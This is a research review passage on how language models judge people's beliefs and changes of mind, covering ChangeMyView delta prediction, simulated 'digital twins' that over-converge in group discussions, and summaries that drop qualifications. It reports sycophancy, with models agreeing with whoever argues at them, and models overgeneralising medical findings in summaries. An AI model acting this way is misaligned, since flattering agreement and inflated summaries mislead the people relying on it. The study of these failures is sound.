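The same problem can make a model deny that a person holds a belief. Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a study in which James Zou and colleagues asked 24 models 13,000 questions. When users stated a belief in the first person ("I believe that…"), models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge it if it was false than if it was true, and tended to correct the user instead. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that…"), the models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%. The weakness therefore matters more for an assistant that keeps notes on its user than for a model that labels other people's posts.

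The wording also makes a large difference. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) took 1,000 statements from the same benchmark, half true and half false, and put each into 18 expressions such as "I suppose", "I was told" and "I am 80% confident". A typical prompt was "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?", with the options yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer was always yes, whether or not X was true.

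The ten open-weight models, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, often answered no. The table shows their average accuracy in percent. For the last column, the prompt also included an instruction to answer the question about the user's belief and not to check facts.

| Wording | True claims | False claims | False claims, no fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 86.2 | 48.3 | 80.7 |
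| Vaguely remember | 83.2 | 33.4 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | 79.0 | 57.0 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 54.4 | 69.1 | 80.6 |

The models were less likely to confirm what a person had said when the person was wrong. For "vaguely remember" and "believe", they confirmed it more often when the claim was true than when it was false, by 50 and 28 points respectively. For "seriously doubt", they confirmed it 14 points less often when the claim was true, which fits this pattern because a person who doubts a true claim is mistaken.

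"Am certain" had almost the same gap (49 points) as "vaguely remember", so firmness alone does not explain the gap. When confidence was stated as a percentage, however, the five largest models confirmed at least 73% of false beliefs at every level from 0% to 80%, and their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points at 100%. A model might therefore start to accept that a user holds a belief when she moves from "I'm 100% confident" to "I'm 80% confident", even though she has only become less sure of it.

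Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to models misreading the task and answering whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. In a sample of 9,000 written-out answers, 43% relied on fact-checking. On false claims, those answers were correct 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Adding an instruction gave stronger evidence than this correlation. Telling models not to fact-check raised accuracy for every type of wording tested, and telling them to fact-check lowered accuracy on false claims. The models could do the task much better than their first answers suggested.

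Another intervention was meant to reduce the models' attention to the claim while they were answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% and hardly affected the model's ability to judge whether the claims were true. It made little difference in eight of the other models, and Llama 3.2 3B got slightly worse.

The test is also limited in two ways. The question repeats the user's own expression, so a model can pass by matching the words. If the model then recorded "I vaguely remember" as "she believes", the test would not detect the lost hedge. The test also covers only claims that are plainly true or false, not attitudes such as support for a policy.

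But people often revise a view because of a factual claim. Suppose the carbon tax supporter says she is less sure about the tax because she read a false claim online that the rebates never reach tenants. A model that only corrected the claim could miss the change in her view, which is real even though her reason for it is mistaken. The findings make this plausible, but neither study tested it.

Models differ too much for one conclusion to fit all current systems. With "believe", Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a newer model, confirmed 33%. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, which may behave differently.

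In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), frontier models made no errors on a related test. They read about one character who holds a false belief and another who knows the truth, and had to say what the second character thinks the first believes. A harder test, described in the LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, asks several questions that all require the same reasoning about what the characters believe and know. On its strictest measure, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, up from 12.3 for the best model of 2023 but below the human score of 87.5. Models often answered one version of a question correctly and another incorrectly, while people scored almost the same on all versions.

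## Can a model tell whether an argument changed someone's mind?

To test whether a model can tell if an argument changed someone's mind, researchers need cases where they know the answer. Most discussions leave no record of whether anyone's view changed. But on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, posters publicly acknowledge the replies that changed their view.

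### What a delta records

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) describes how the forum works. A poster states an opinion and gives reasons for it in at least 500 characters. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers with a delta (Δ), a mathematical symbol for change, and explains why and how the view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the delta and keeps a leaderboard of the users who have earned the most.

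A partial change of mind is enough for a user to award a delta on ChangeMyView. The forum's rules, as *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018) reproduces them, ask users to award one if their view "has changed in some way". A reply only has to challenge one aspect of the view, "however minor". Priniski and Horne likewise write in *Attitude Change on Reddit's Change My View* (2018) that users can award a delta if they "even partially change their mind".

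Users sometimes award deltas for very small changes of mind. The Next Web's *Reddit's r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019) describes a poster who wanted hospitals to admit overweight people by force, as they do some people with anorexia. Another user replied that hospitals admit anorexia patients because of immediate dangers such as dehydration, and that they also treat obese patients who are in immediate danger. The poster awarded a delta but wrote that the point addressed "a small part of what I've been thinking".

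A poster can also give deltas to several replies for different reasons. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) mentions a poster who thought the law should treat massive companies and local businesses differently. The poster gave deltas to three replies, which argued that "large" and "small" would be hard to define, that the law already treats the two differently, and that the change would probably hurt the people it was meant to help. Someone could accept all three points and still think the principle is right, and the number of deltas doesn't show whether this poster did.

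### From a delta to a yes or no

Tan and colleagues collected more than 20,000 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. In a blog post about the data, Tan gives the example of a post arguing that people should be free to opt out of taxes. Its "delta_label" is "False" because nobody persuaded the poster. The label is "True" if the poster awards a delta, however large or small the change of mind.

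Suppose the carbon tax supporter had posted her view on the forum. Her answer to an objection could lead to these labels:

| Her answer | What changed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Δ You've convinced me, I'm against it now." | Stance flip | True |
| "Δ I didn't know it hit poor households hardest. I'd want rebates." | Conceded sub-claim and new condition | True |
| "Δ I still support it, but I'm less sure." | Lower confidence | True |
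| "I'll have to think about that." | Nothing yet, or a doubt she keeps to herself | False |

Labels of "for" and "against" group a partial revision with no change, while the delta groups it with a complete reversal. The delta can also miss changes because, as Priniski and Horne point out, users may be unwilling to award one even when their attitude has changed.

Tan and colleagues released the full discussions along with the labels, so a researcher could read the posters' explanations and sort the deltas by how much each view had changed.

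### Predicting a poster's reaction

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used the corpus to compare models' judgments with those of the posters. They looked for direct replies that had earned a delta without further discussion, so that each delta reflected a single argument. They then paired each one with a randomly chosen direct reply to the same post that had earned no delta, which gave them 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts.

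Eight models judged every reply separately, each under two prompts. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.5, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and two sizes of Qwen2.5. In the first-person prompt, Chen and colleagues told the model it was the original poster and asked whether the reply had changed its view. In the observer prompt, they told it that it was an impartial outsider and asked it to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. The model had to answer yes or no and justify its answer.

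Neither prompt included the poster's response to the reply, so the models had to predict a reaction from an opinion and an argument. That is much harder than recording a change the poster has stated, such as "I still support it, but I'm less sure." The study is good evidence of how well models predict a change of mind, but little evidence of how well they record one that a person has described.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two sets of labels:

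κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement was 0.5 however often a model answered yes. The formula then simplifies to

κ = 1 − 2 × error rate

GPT-5.5 did best in the first-person version. It misjudged 41.1% of the replies, which gives a kappa of 1 − 2 × 0.411 = 0.178. GPT-4o-mini did worst, with an error rate of 46.1% and a kappa of 0.079. A coin toss would be wrong about half the time, so even the best model did only slightly better than chance.

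Chen and colleagues compared the models with the posters, who knew whether their own minds had changed. They did not ask other people to try the task, so these scores don't show that models are worse at it than people. In a pilot study for a related task, Tan and colleagues showed annotators two original posts and asked which poster was open to persuasion. The annotators did no better than chance. They had less information than the models, which also saw the argument, but their result suggests that an outsider can't learn much about a person's openness from the post.

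Some of the "no" labels may also be wrong or have little to do with the argument. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a reply counts as unsuccessful even if it persuaded the poster later in the same exchange. The poster may also never have read the reply. Timing also matters. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. The prompts in the 2026 study did not include the order of the replies.

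The models agreed with one another more than with the posters, with kappas between 0.190 and 0.548. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's. But human outsiders might also agree with one another more than with the poster, because none of them would know what the poster was thinking.

### Receptive and resistant errors

The models had similar error rates but made different kinds of errors. Chen and colleagues call a model "resistant" if it mostly missed changes that the posters had acknowledged, and "receptive" if it mostly reported changes that they had not. The table gives the errors as percentages of all judgments.

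| Model and prompt | Missed a change | Reported a change wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, first person | 30.9 | 13.4 | 44.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, first person | 21.7 | 21.8 | 43.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, first person | 8.0 | 37.6 | 45.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, observer | 38.2 | 8.6 | 46.8 |

In the first-person version, GPT-4o-mini and the larger Qwen model were also resistant, while GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller Qwen model were receptive. MiniMax-M2.5 was balanced, but this may be partly because its answers were inconsistent. When Chen and colleagues ran the experiment three times, the model gave the same answer every time for only 58.5% of the replies.

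Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite made nearly opposite errors under the two prompts. It answered that its view had changed for about 80% of the replies when prompted as the poster, but predicted a change for only about 20% when prompted as an observer of the same exchanges. Its two answers matched for only 41% of the replies. Its total error rate rose by just over one percentage point, so the reversal would not have been visible from a single accuracy score.

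The other models moved in the same direction. As observers, all eight missed more changes, reported fewer changes that hadn't happened, and were resistant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first-person prompt, which addresses the challenger's argument directly to the model, encourages sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the person they are talking to. They note that people tend to show the opposite pattern, expecting a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves.

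Another possible reason is that an observer has good grounds to expect no change. About 70% of the discussions that Tan and colleagues analysed did not persuade the poster, and only about 1% of replies in Na and DeDeo's larger collection earned a delta. A model that had learned how rare deltas are would often answer no, which would lower its score on a test where half the correct answers are yes.

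The rarity of deltas would also make such a model less useful on a real forum. If 10 of 1,000 replies earned a delta and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite made errors at the same rates as in the study, it would identify about 8 of the 10 with the first-person prompt and wrongly report a change for about 740 other replies. With the observer prompt, it would identify about 2 and wrongly report a change for about 170. The real numbers would probably be different, since many forum replies aren't arguments, but almost all of the reported changes would still be wrong.

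Which kind of error matters more depends on the task. A model that plays a person in a simulated discussion is in the first-person position, where half of the models were receptive. A model that labels other people's discussions is closer to the observer position, where the larger risk is missing a change of mind.

### What the models' answers depended on

Chen and colleagues also examined which features of the texts went with a "yes". Longer replies and replies with links were more likely to get a "yes" from both posters and models. Replies that used different words from the original post were more likely to persuade the posters, but the models were less likely to answer yes to them. Confident wording helped slightly with the posters and made no clear difference to the models. Agreement was about as low for factual claims as for value judgments and policies.

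Other comparisons in the study are weaker. For example, posters awarded deltas to 42% of the replies that relied only on emotion, while the models answered yes to 24% of them on average, but such replies made up just 1% of the data (about 60).

The models also answered yes more often when the original post contained many words such as "I" and "my", and less often when it was long. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the posters' own decisions, which had no link to the use of these words and a much weaker link to length. But the pairing largely guarantees that result, because every post appears equally often with a successful and an unsuccessful reply, so nothing about the post alone can predict which replies succeeded. The data therefore can't show whether people who write "I" more often are easier to persuade.

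### Forecasting a delta in an unfinished discussion

A model might do better if it could read part of the discussion that followed. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) cut off discussions from the same corpus at a random point. They then asked two versions of Llama 3.1 to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely the poster was to change their opinion. They converted the ratings to probabilities and calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

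The larger model scored 0.312 and the smaller one 0.282. Freeborn and colleagues then used a small amount of data to adjust the forecasts, which improved the scores to 0.238 and 0.236. Both were still slightly worse than a reference forecast based on the overall rate of deltas. Llama 3.1 is an old model family, so newer models may forecast better.

Freeborn and colleagues also had models label the strategies in each reply. Conceding a point or offering a compromise was the strongest predictor of a delta, while challenging the poster's assumptions made one less likely. This may be because a challenger who offers a compromise asks for a smaller change. A poster who accepts the compromise has partly revised their view, but the record is the same as if they had abandoned it.

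### Why the size of the change is missing

Freeborn and colleagues distinguish full reversals from modifications, in which posters revise or qualify their position, and from concessions, in which they acknowledge good points without fully changing their minds. But they forecast only whether the poster awarded a delta, a measure they call "necessarily coarse". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their labels have the same problem, combining "partial concessions and complete shifts".

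Their prompt told models that a delta does not require giving up the original view, but it defined a change as "a total shift or a substantial adjustment", after which the original claim "no longer fully represents what you believe". Posters on the forum can award deltas for smaller changes. The poster who changed "a small part" of his thinking about hospitals awarded one, but a model that followed the prompt could reasonably answer no, and the study would count that as an error. This difference may explain some of the changes that models missed, but not the ones they wrongly reported.

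In an appendix, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate, from 0 to 100, how much change of belief each model expressed in the written justification for its answer. The ratings put the justifications in nearly the same order as people did (Kendall's τ = 0.889, where 1 means an identical order). The five text features most strongly related to these ratings had effects in the same direction as in the yes-or-no analysis.

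However, the study has scores only for the models' justifications, not for the posters, so the two can't be compared. Suppose the carbon tax supporter awards a delta after her support falls from 85 to 60. Two models playing her both answer yes, but one explains that it still supports the tax and now wants rebates, while the other explains that it now opposes the tax. GPT-5.1 would probably give the second model a higher score. The study would count both answers as correct, even though the second turns a partial revision into a stance flip.

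The study therefore shows that models often misjudge whether a change occurred, and that the prompt affects which way they err, but it can't show whether they exaggerate the size of a change. To test this, researchers could use the same scale to rate both the models' justifications and the explanations that posters wrote with their deltas, then compare the ratings.

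## When a model stands in for a person, does it change its mind too much?

Chen and colleagues found that half of the models they tested reported a change of mind too often when playing the poster on ChangeMyView, but that test covered one reply at a time. Researchers also have models play people through whole discussions, because simulations are quicker and cheaper than studies with real participants. The results are only useful if the simulated people change their minds about as much as real people would. If each simulated person changes their mind a little too easily, the group ends up agreeing more than the human group it stands for, which is called over-convergence.

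### Digital twins in group discussions

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 2,788 people in the United States responded to discussion in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Participants first rated the statement privately from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree), with no neutral option, and explained their rating. They then met the other three members one at a time. At each meeting, both people wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement privately again.

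Chuang and colleagues then made a "digital twin" of each participant, a model instructed to play that person. The twin received the person's demographic profile, first rating, explanation and first post. In the main test, the twins talked only to each other, so models wrote everything after the first posts.

The main measure is the standard deviation (SD) of the ratings in a group, which is larger when members disagree more:

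change in spread = SD of final ratings − SD of first ratings

A negative result means the group moved closer together. The table shows the averages for groups held out of the training data. For public posts, another model estimated the ratings from the text.

| Group | Public posts | Private ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Twins, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Twins, same model after fine-tuning | −0.11 | −0.06 |

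The spread of private ratings shrank more than three times as much among the twins as among the people. Two other small open models converged even more (−0.58 for Qwen3.5-4B and −0.48 for Mistral 7B). On topics that the researchers had kept out of the training data, the Llama twins' public posts converged about as much as people's (−0.10 for the twins and −0.11 for people), but their private ratings converged far more (−0.47 for the twins and −0.08 for people).

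Fine-tuning the models, or training them further, on messages that real participants had written removed most of the excess convergence, so over-convergence can't be a fixed property of these models. On familiar topics, the fine-tuned Llama twins' private ratings converged slightly less than people's, although their public posts converged slightly more. On new topics, the private ratings of all three fine-tuned models still converged too much (−0.12 for Llama, −0.20 for Mistral and −0.30 for Qwen).

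### Movement towards the middle

Chuang and colleagues also compared where people and twins started and finished. They built a transition matrix for each group, a six-by-six table with a row for each first rating and a column for each final rating, and measured the distance between the two tables, where 0 means they are identical. Fine-tuning reduced the distance from 0.88 to 0.36 for private ratings and from 0.79 to 0.26 for public posts. Before fine-tuning, twins that started at the ends of the scale moved inwards more often than people did.

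A group can converge this way without anyone changing sides. Suppose two members start at 1 and two at 6, and all four move two points towards the middle:

| | Ratings | Average | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 1, 6, 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| After | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

All four have become much less sure, but none has made a stance flip. The average is unchanged because their movements cancel out.

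This helps explain a result that seems to contradict the others. In a subset of 39 groups, people's private ratings fell by 0.36 points on average, while the original Llama twins' ratings rose by only 0.14. But the typical distance between two members' private ratings shrank by 0.44 points among the twins and grew by 0.02 among the people. The twins had lost much of the disagreement that the people kept, although they had not been won over to one side in greater numbers.

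When a twin's rating moves toward the middle of the scale, it can show a partial change of mind that the person never had. For example, a participant may still be certain at the end while their twin only leans the same way. The change in a Llama twin's private rating differed from the change in its person's rating by an average of 1.73 points, which fine-tuning reduced to 0.90. Both averages also include twins that moved too little.

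### A twin that changed sides

Some twins did completely reverse their stance. One participant gave a rating of 1 to the statement that news organisations do a good job of reporting on government leaders, because she thought billionaires own the big outlets and benefit from division. After three conversations, she still rated it 1 and trusted only small independent outlets.

Her twin began with the same rating, explanation and first post. In the first conversation, it agreed with its partner that public watchdogs and investigative journalists might make up for biased coverage. By the second, it described the owners' influence as "perhaps NOT insurmountable", and it then discussed fact-checkers, more diverse newsrooms and independent oversight. Its final rating was 6, and it wrote that it now strongly agreed that news organisations were doing well.

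The twin's reasons don't support that conclusion. They are mostly proposals for improving the news, and someone can think fact-checkers would help and still think today's coverage is bad. One proposal, support for small independent publishers, was close to what the participant herself believed. The reasons would justify at most a partial revision, perhaps from "certainly disagree" to "probably disagree", but the twin reported a complete reversal. Chuang and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often twins changed sides.

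The fine-tuned twin finished at 1, like the participant, but its conversation didn't match hers well. In the second round, the twin and its partner repeated almost the same sentence about Trump to each other. A simulation can therefore match a person's final stance without reproducing how the person defended it.

### A task with a right answer

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) uses the Wason card selection task, a puzzle with a correct answer. This makes it possible to check whether a simulated group was right to agree, which nobody can do on questions of opinion. Players see four cards, for example A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The correct answer is A and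 7, because only those cards could break the rule, but many people choose A and 4.

Shao took 100 recorded group discussions of the puzzle and replaced each participant with a language-model agent that started from that person's answer. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in a chat mode and a reasoning mode. In the main version, Shao instructed each agent to defend its assigned answer and reminded it of that answer at every turn. No agent saw the correct answer or the others' starting answers.

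The share of human groups that reached full agreement depends on how it is counted. It is 24% based on everyone's last recorded choice, but about a fifth of participants never posted a message, and one silent person's old answer is enough to break a consensus. The agents almost always posted, so Shao also compared the 45 groups in which every person had taken part. In those groups, 51.1% of the human discussions ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% for chat agents and 95.6% for reasoning agents. He chose this comparison after seeing the results, but the planned comparison of all 100 groups showed an even larger gap.

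Chat agents kept their starting answer in 34.6% of cases and reasoning agents in 17.1%. Changing was often sensible, since only about 11% of the starting answers were correct. After the discussion, 33% of people were right, compared with 58% of chat agents and 85% of reasoning agents. Shao gives no figure for how many people kept their answers, so the low rates for agents don't by themselves show that they changed their minds too easily.

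But the agents also agreed when they were wrong. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle", so that a model could not rely on having seen the standard answer. The reasoning agents still reached full agreement in 98.7% of groups, and in 74.0% of groups they agreed on a wrong answer.

### Giving credit for a partly correct answer

Shao also measured how often a group's average score rose during the discussion. With marks only for a fully correct answer, 41% of human groups improved. With marks for partly correct answers, 77% did. The second method uses the Jaccard index:

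score = cards in both the given and the correct answer / cards in either answer

| Answer | Fully correct only | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|
| A and 4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| A | 0 | 1/2 |
| A, 4 and 7 | 0 | 2/3 |
| A and 7 | 1 | 1 |

A player who goes from "A and 4" to "A, 4 and 7" has understood why the 7 matters but hasn't yet dropped the 4. The strict method gives her zero both times, so her change isn't counted. If nobody else's score in her group improves either, the group counts as having learned nothing.

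The strict method also makes the difference between people and agents look larger. It shows 85.3% of the reasoning agents' groups improving, 44 points more than the human groups. With partial credit, the agents' figure rises to 94.7% and the difference falls to 18 points. Human groups evidently made a lot of progress that stopped short of the full solution, which the strict method doesn't count.

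### Agents that changed too little

Shao found the opposite error in a smaller test, on a question with no correct answer. In a Japanese classroom, twenty people in five groups discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Those who had looked for jobs and those who had not began with clearly different opinions. Shao measured the distance between the two sides' average ratings on five questions. Among the people, it fell from 2.59 before they read about the subject to 0.60 after the discussion.

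The simulated groups closed only about a third of that distance in two versions of the test and 64% in a third, where the prompts kept repeating each agent's starting opinion. Part of the shortfall arises because the agents began from the opinions people held after the reading. When Shao measured both people and agents from that point, the first two versions closed even less, about 24% of the distance that people closed.

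This is weak evidence, because there were so few people and only one run of each version. The measure also differs from the one in the card task, since two camps can move closer on average without their members agreeing. Shao processed the students' writing with an open model on a local computer, so the subject may not be the only relevant difference. A lack of correct answers can't be enough on its own to make agents stubborn, because the twins in DEBATE converged too much on questions of opinion. The result does show that simulations don't always over-converge.

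### A chatbot that argued its own side

Other evidence comes from conversations between people and a model. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 Americans and gave each one a controversial topic, such as whether high schools should make community service compulsory. A control group read a fixed statement arguing against their view. The others debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, and in about half of these debates GPT-4o also had the participant's personal details and initial opinions.

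The chatbot argued against the participant instead of playing them. Its prompt assigned it the opposite of the participant's view, either strong agreement or strong disagreement with the proposal, and said it "may evolve" its stance if the user made compelling points. The study therefore measures how a model gives up its own assigned position, which is only indirect evidence about how it would simulate someone else.

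On a five-point scale, participants' ratings changed by 0.87 points on average with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one. The control group's ratings changed by 0.75, so talking to a chatbot made no clear difference. The standard chatbot's stance moved by 1.19 points and the personalised chatbot's by 1.48. A move from the end of the scale to neutral is two points, so the average chatbot softened its position without changing sides. In 133 of the 166 debates, the participant and the chatbot moved closer together without swapping positions, and in 89 of those the chatbot moved more.

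The chatbot had more room to move towards the other side than most people, because it always started at the end of the scale. The size of its movement is also uncertain, because GPT-4o rated its own final stance. In a sample of 50 final arguments, its rating matched the majority label of two human raters and GPT-4.1 only 66% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also converted the original nine-point ratings to five points, so a move from 9 to 8 disappeared while a move from 8 to 7 counted as a full point.

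A separate classifier labelled each speaker in the debates, turn by turn, as moving towards the proposal, moving away from it or staying the same. The labels recorded the direction of a change but not its size, so if the carbon tax supporter had taken part, "I'd want rebates first" and "I'm against it now" could both have counted as moving away.

The classifier could also treat politeness as a change of position. In the debate about community service, a participant said a school requirement had led her to love volunteering. The chatbot, which was arguing against the requirement, thanked her and said her story showed how a requirement can "spark a passion for volunteering". The classifier labelled this reply as moving towards the proposal. The reply was at least a concession, but someone could say the same and still oppose compulsory service.

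### Smaller changes, made too often

Newer and larger models made a different error when they only had to predict one person's reaction to a few comments. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated it again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then played each participant, given that person's profile, first rating and the same comments.

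The models changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by a single point. People who changed their ratings tended to move further than the models. Most of the models also chose the neutral answer too often.

Suppose one reader strongly supports basic income before and after reading the comments, while another goes from supporting it to opposing it. A model with this habit might predict that the first reader moves down to "agree" and the second only to "neutral". It would predict a partial change for the first reader, who didn't change at all, and miss that the second switched sides. The average size of the predicted changes could still be almost right, even though both predictions were wrong.

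Pohl and colleagues found no systematic error in the direction of the final ratings for five of the six models. Individual predictions were still off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average, depending on the model. These results required giving the models each person's real first rating. When the models had to infer a starting view from the person's demographics and personality, they failed to predict the final views.

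These findings are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to turn partial changes into full reversals, but they are more consistent with over-convergence. In a longer simulation, each rating becomes the starting point for the next step, so frequent small moves towards other people's views could add up. Pohl and colleagues warn of such "simulation drift", although they tested only a single step. DEBATE offers some support, because twins made larger errors when they talked to other twins than when they continued conversations that people had written.

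### Why simulated people move too much

One explanation is that models accommodate whoever they are talking to. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, and Jiang and colleagues' chatbots moved towards the user's view even though their role was to argue. The effect could be worse in a group of only models, since every speaker would give way to the others. But Jiang and colleagues' prompt invited the chatbots to change their stance, so the result doesn't show how much they would have moved without that invitation.

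Politeness can't be the whole explanation, because models also respond strongly when there is no conversation. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) had 12 open models play 341 people who had rated political statements, seen how others rated them and then had a chance to change their answers. The models changed their ratings more than people did. The paper also correlates each change with the gap between the participant's first rating and the average rating of the others. This correlation was higher for the models in 11 of 12 comparisons, and averaged 0.47 for the six models without extended reasoning, compared with 0.33 for people. The models had only the participants' demographic and personality data and chose their own first ratings, so they often started from different positions than the people they played. In DEBATE, the twins had the real starting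 views and also followed their partners' stances more closely than people did.

Simulations without any human comparison show the same openness to others. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had groups of five identical agents discuss an invented man called Noah for 20 rounds. They fitted the results to a standard formula for social influence:

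new opinion = s × (weighted average of the group's latest opinions) + (1 − s) × starting opinion

The average also includes the agent's own latest opinion. Susceptibility to the group, s, ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large, so the starting opinion had a weight of only 2% to 18%. The prompt told agents to "combine others' messages with your previous opinions", which probably explains some of this low weight. He and colleagues also measured opinions by the positive or negative tone of the messages, which is a rough guide to what an agent thinks of Noah.

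Shao's card task provides the best evidence for peer influence because he ran it with and without the other agents' messages. Chat agents reached full agreement in 31% of groups when they could not see the messages and in 87% when they could. The share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from about 5% to 32%. But reasoning agents already agreed in 91% of groups without seeing any messages, always on the correct answer, because they had dropped their assigned answers and solved the puzzle themselves. Agents that run on the same model can therefore agree just because the model gives them all the same answer.

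Losing track of the starting view may contribute too. When Chuang and colleagues removed the first rating, explanation and post from the memory of GPT-4o mini twins, the fall in private spread grew from 0.32 to 0.59. But reminders had limited effect in the card task. Telling chat agents to defend their assigned answers reduced the share of groups reaching full agreement from 98.7% to 81.7%, and repeating the answer at every turn raised it to 86.0%. Researchers can also set explicit rules for how far a simulated person's view may move.

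Having to give a final answer explains less than these other factors. Every agent in the card task had to give one, while a person's recorded answer might be an old choice she never confirmed. When Shao used only the answers people had submitted, agents still reached full agreement more often than people, by 34.0 points for chat and 43.9 for reasoning, almost the same as in the groups where everyone spoke. Letting the discussions continue after the agents had agreed also made little difference. In DEBATE, people and twins chose from the same six options, so the need to choose can't explain why the twins converged more. The twin that ended up praising the news could have picked "probably disagree", which would have fitted its reasons far better than "certainly agree".

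## Do summaries drop the qualifications in what people said?

A model that summarises what a person said is more likely to get their view right than a model that plays the person, because it starts from the person's own words instead of making up what they say next. But every summary leaves something out, and the words that limit a view are short and easy to drop.

Suppose a resident says this at a public meeting:

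> "I've backed closing the centre to cars from the start. I'm maybe a bit less sure now, because some of the shops might lose trade. I'd still close it, as long as the buses run until midnight. But the delivery rules in this draft are hopeless."

Two short summaries could read:

- Summary A: "She supports closing the centre to cars, though it will cost shops trade, and she wants better delivery rules."
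- Summary B: "She has become less sure about closing the centre because of the shops, and she calls the delivery rules hopeless."

Summary A correctly identifies her as a supporter, but it omits her condition about the buses and her loss of confidence. It also turns "some of the shops might lose trade" into a general prediction. Everything in summary B is true, but it keeps her newest statements and drops the support they qualified, so a reader could easily take her for an opponent.

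Someone comparing summary A with her earlier statements would miss the change in her view, and someone comparing summary B with them would overestimate it. A model that tends to make statements firmer could cause either error, depending on whether it strengthens her support or her doubts.

### Scientific findings that lose their limits

The most detailed evidence on lost qualifications comes from summaries of scientific research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

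Peters and Chin-Yee call a conclusion "generalised" if it has at least one of these features:

- It is a generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It gives a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people in the study.
- It recommends an action.

All other conclusions are "restricted". A model overgeneralises when its summary contains a generalised conclusion and the original does not. In one case, the original reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary omitted the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients.

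Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one, first when the model was asked only for a summary and then when it was also told not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
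| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in every model here except Claude, and raised their odds by a factor of 1.9 across all the models. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they did not test that explanation. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced the problem. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7.

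People also exaggerate research, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The comparison covered GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek but not Claude, which had done best on the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university press offices, which have more reason to hype results, might overgeneralise more than these experts.

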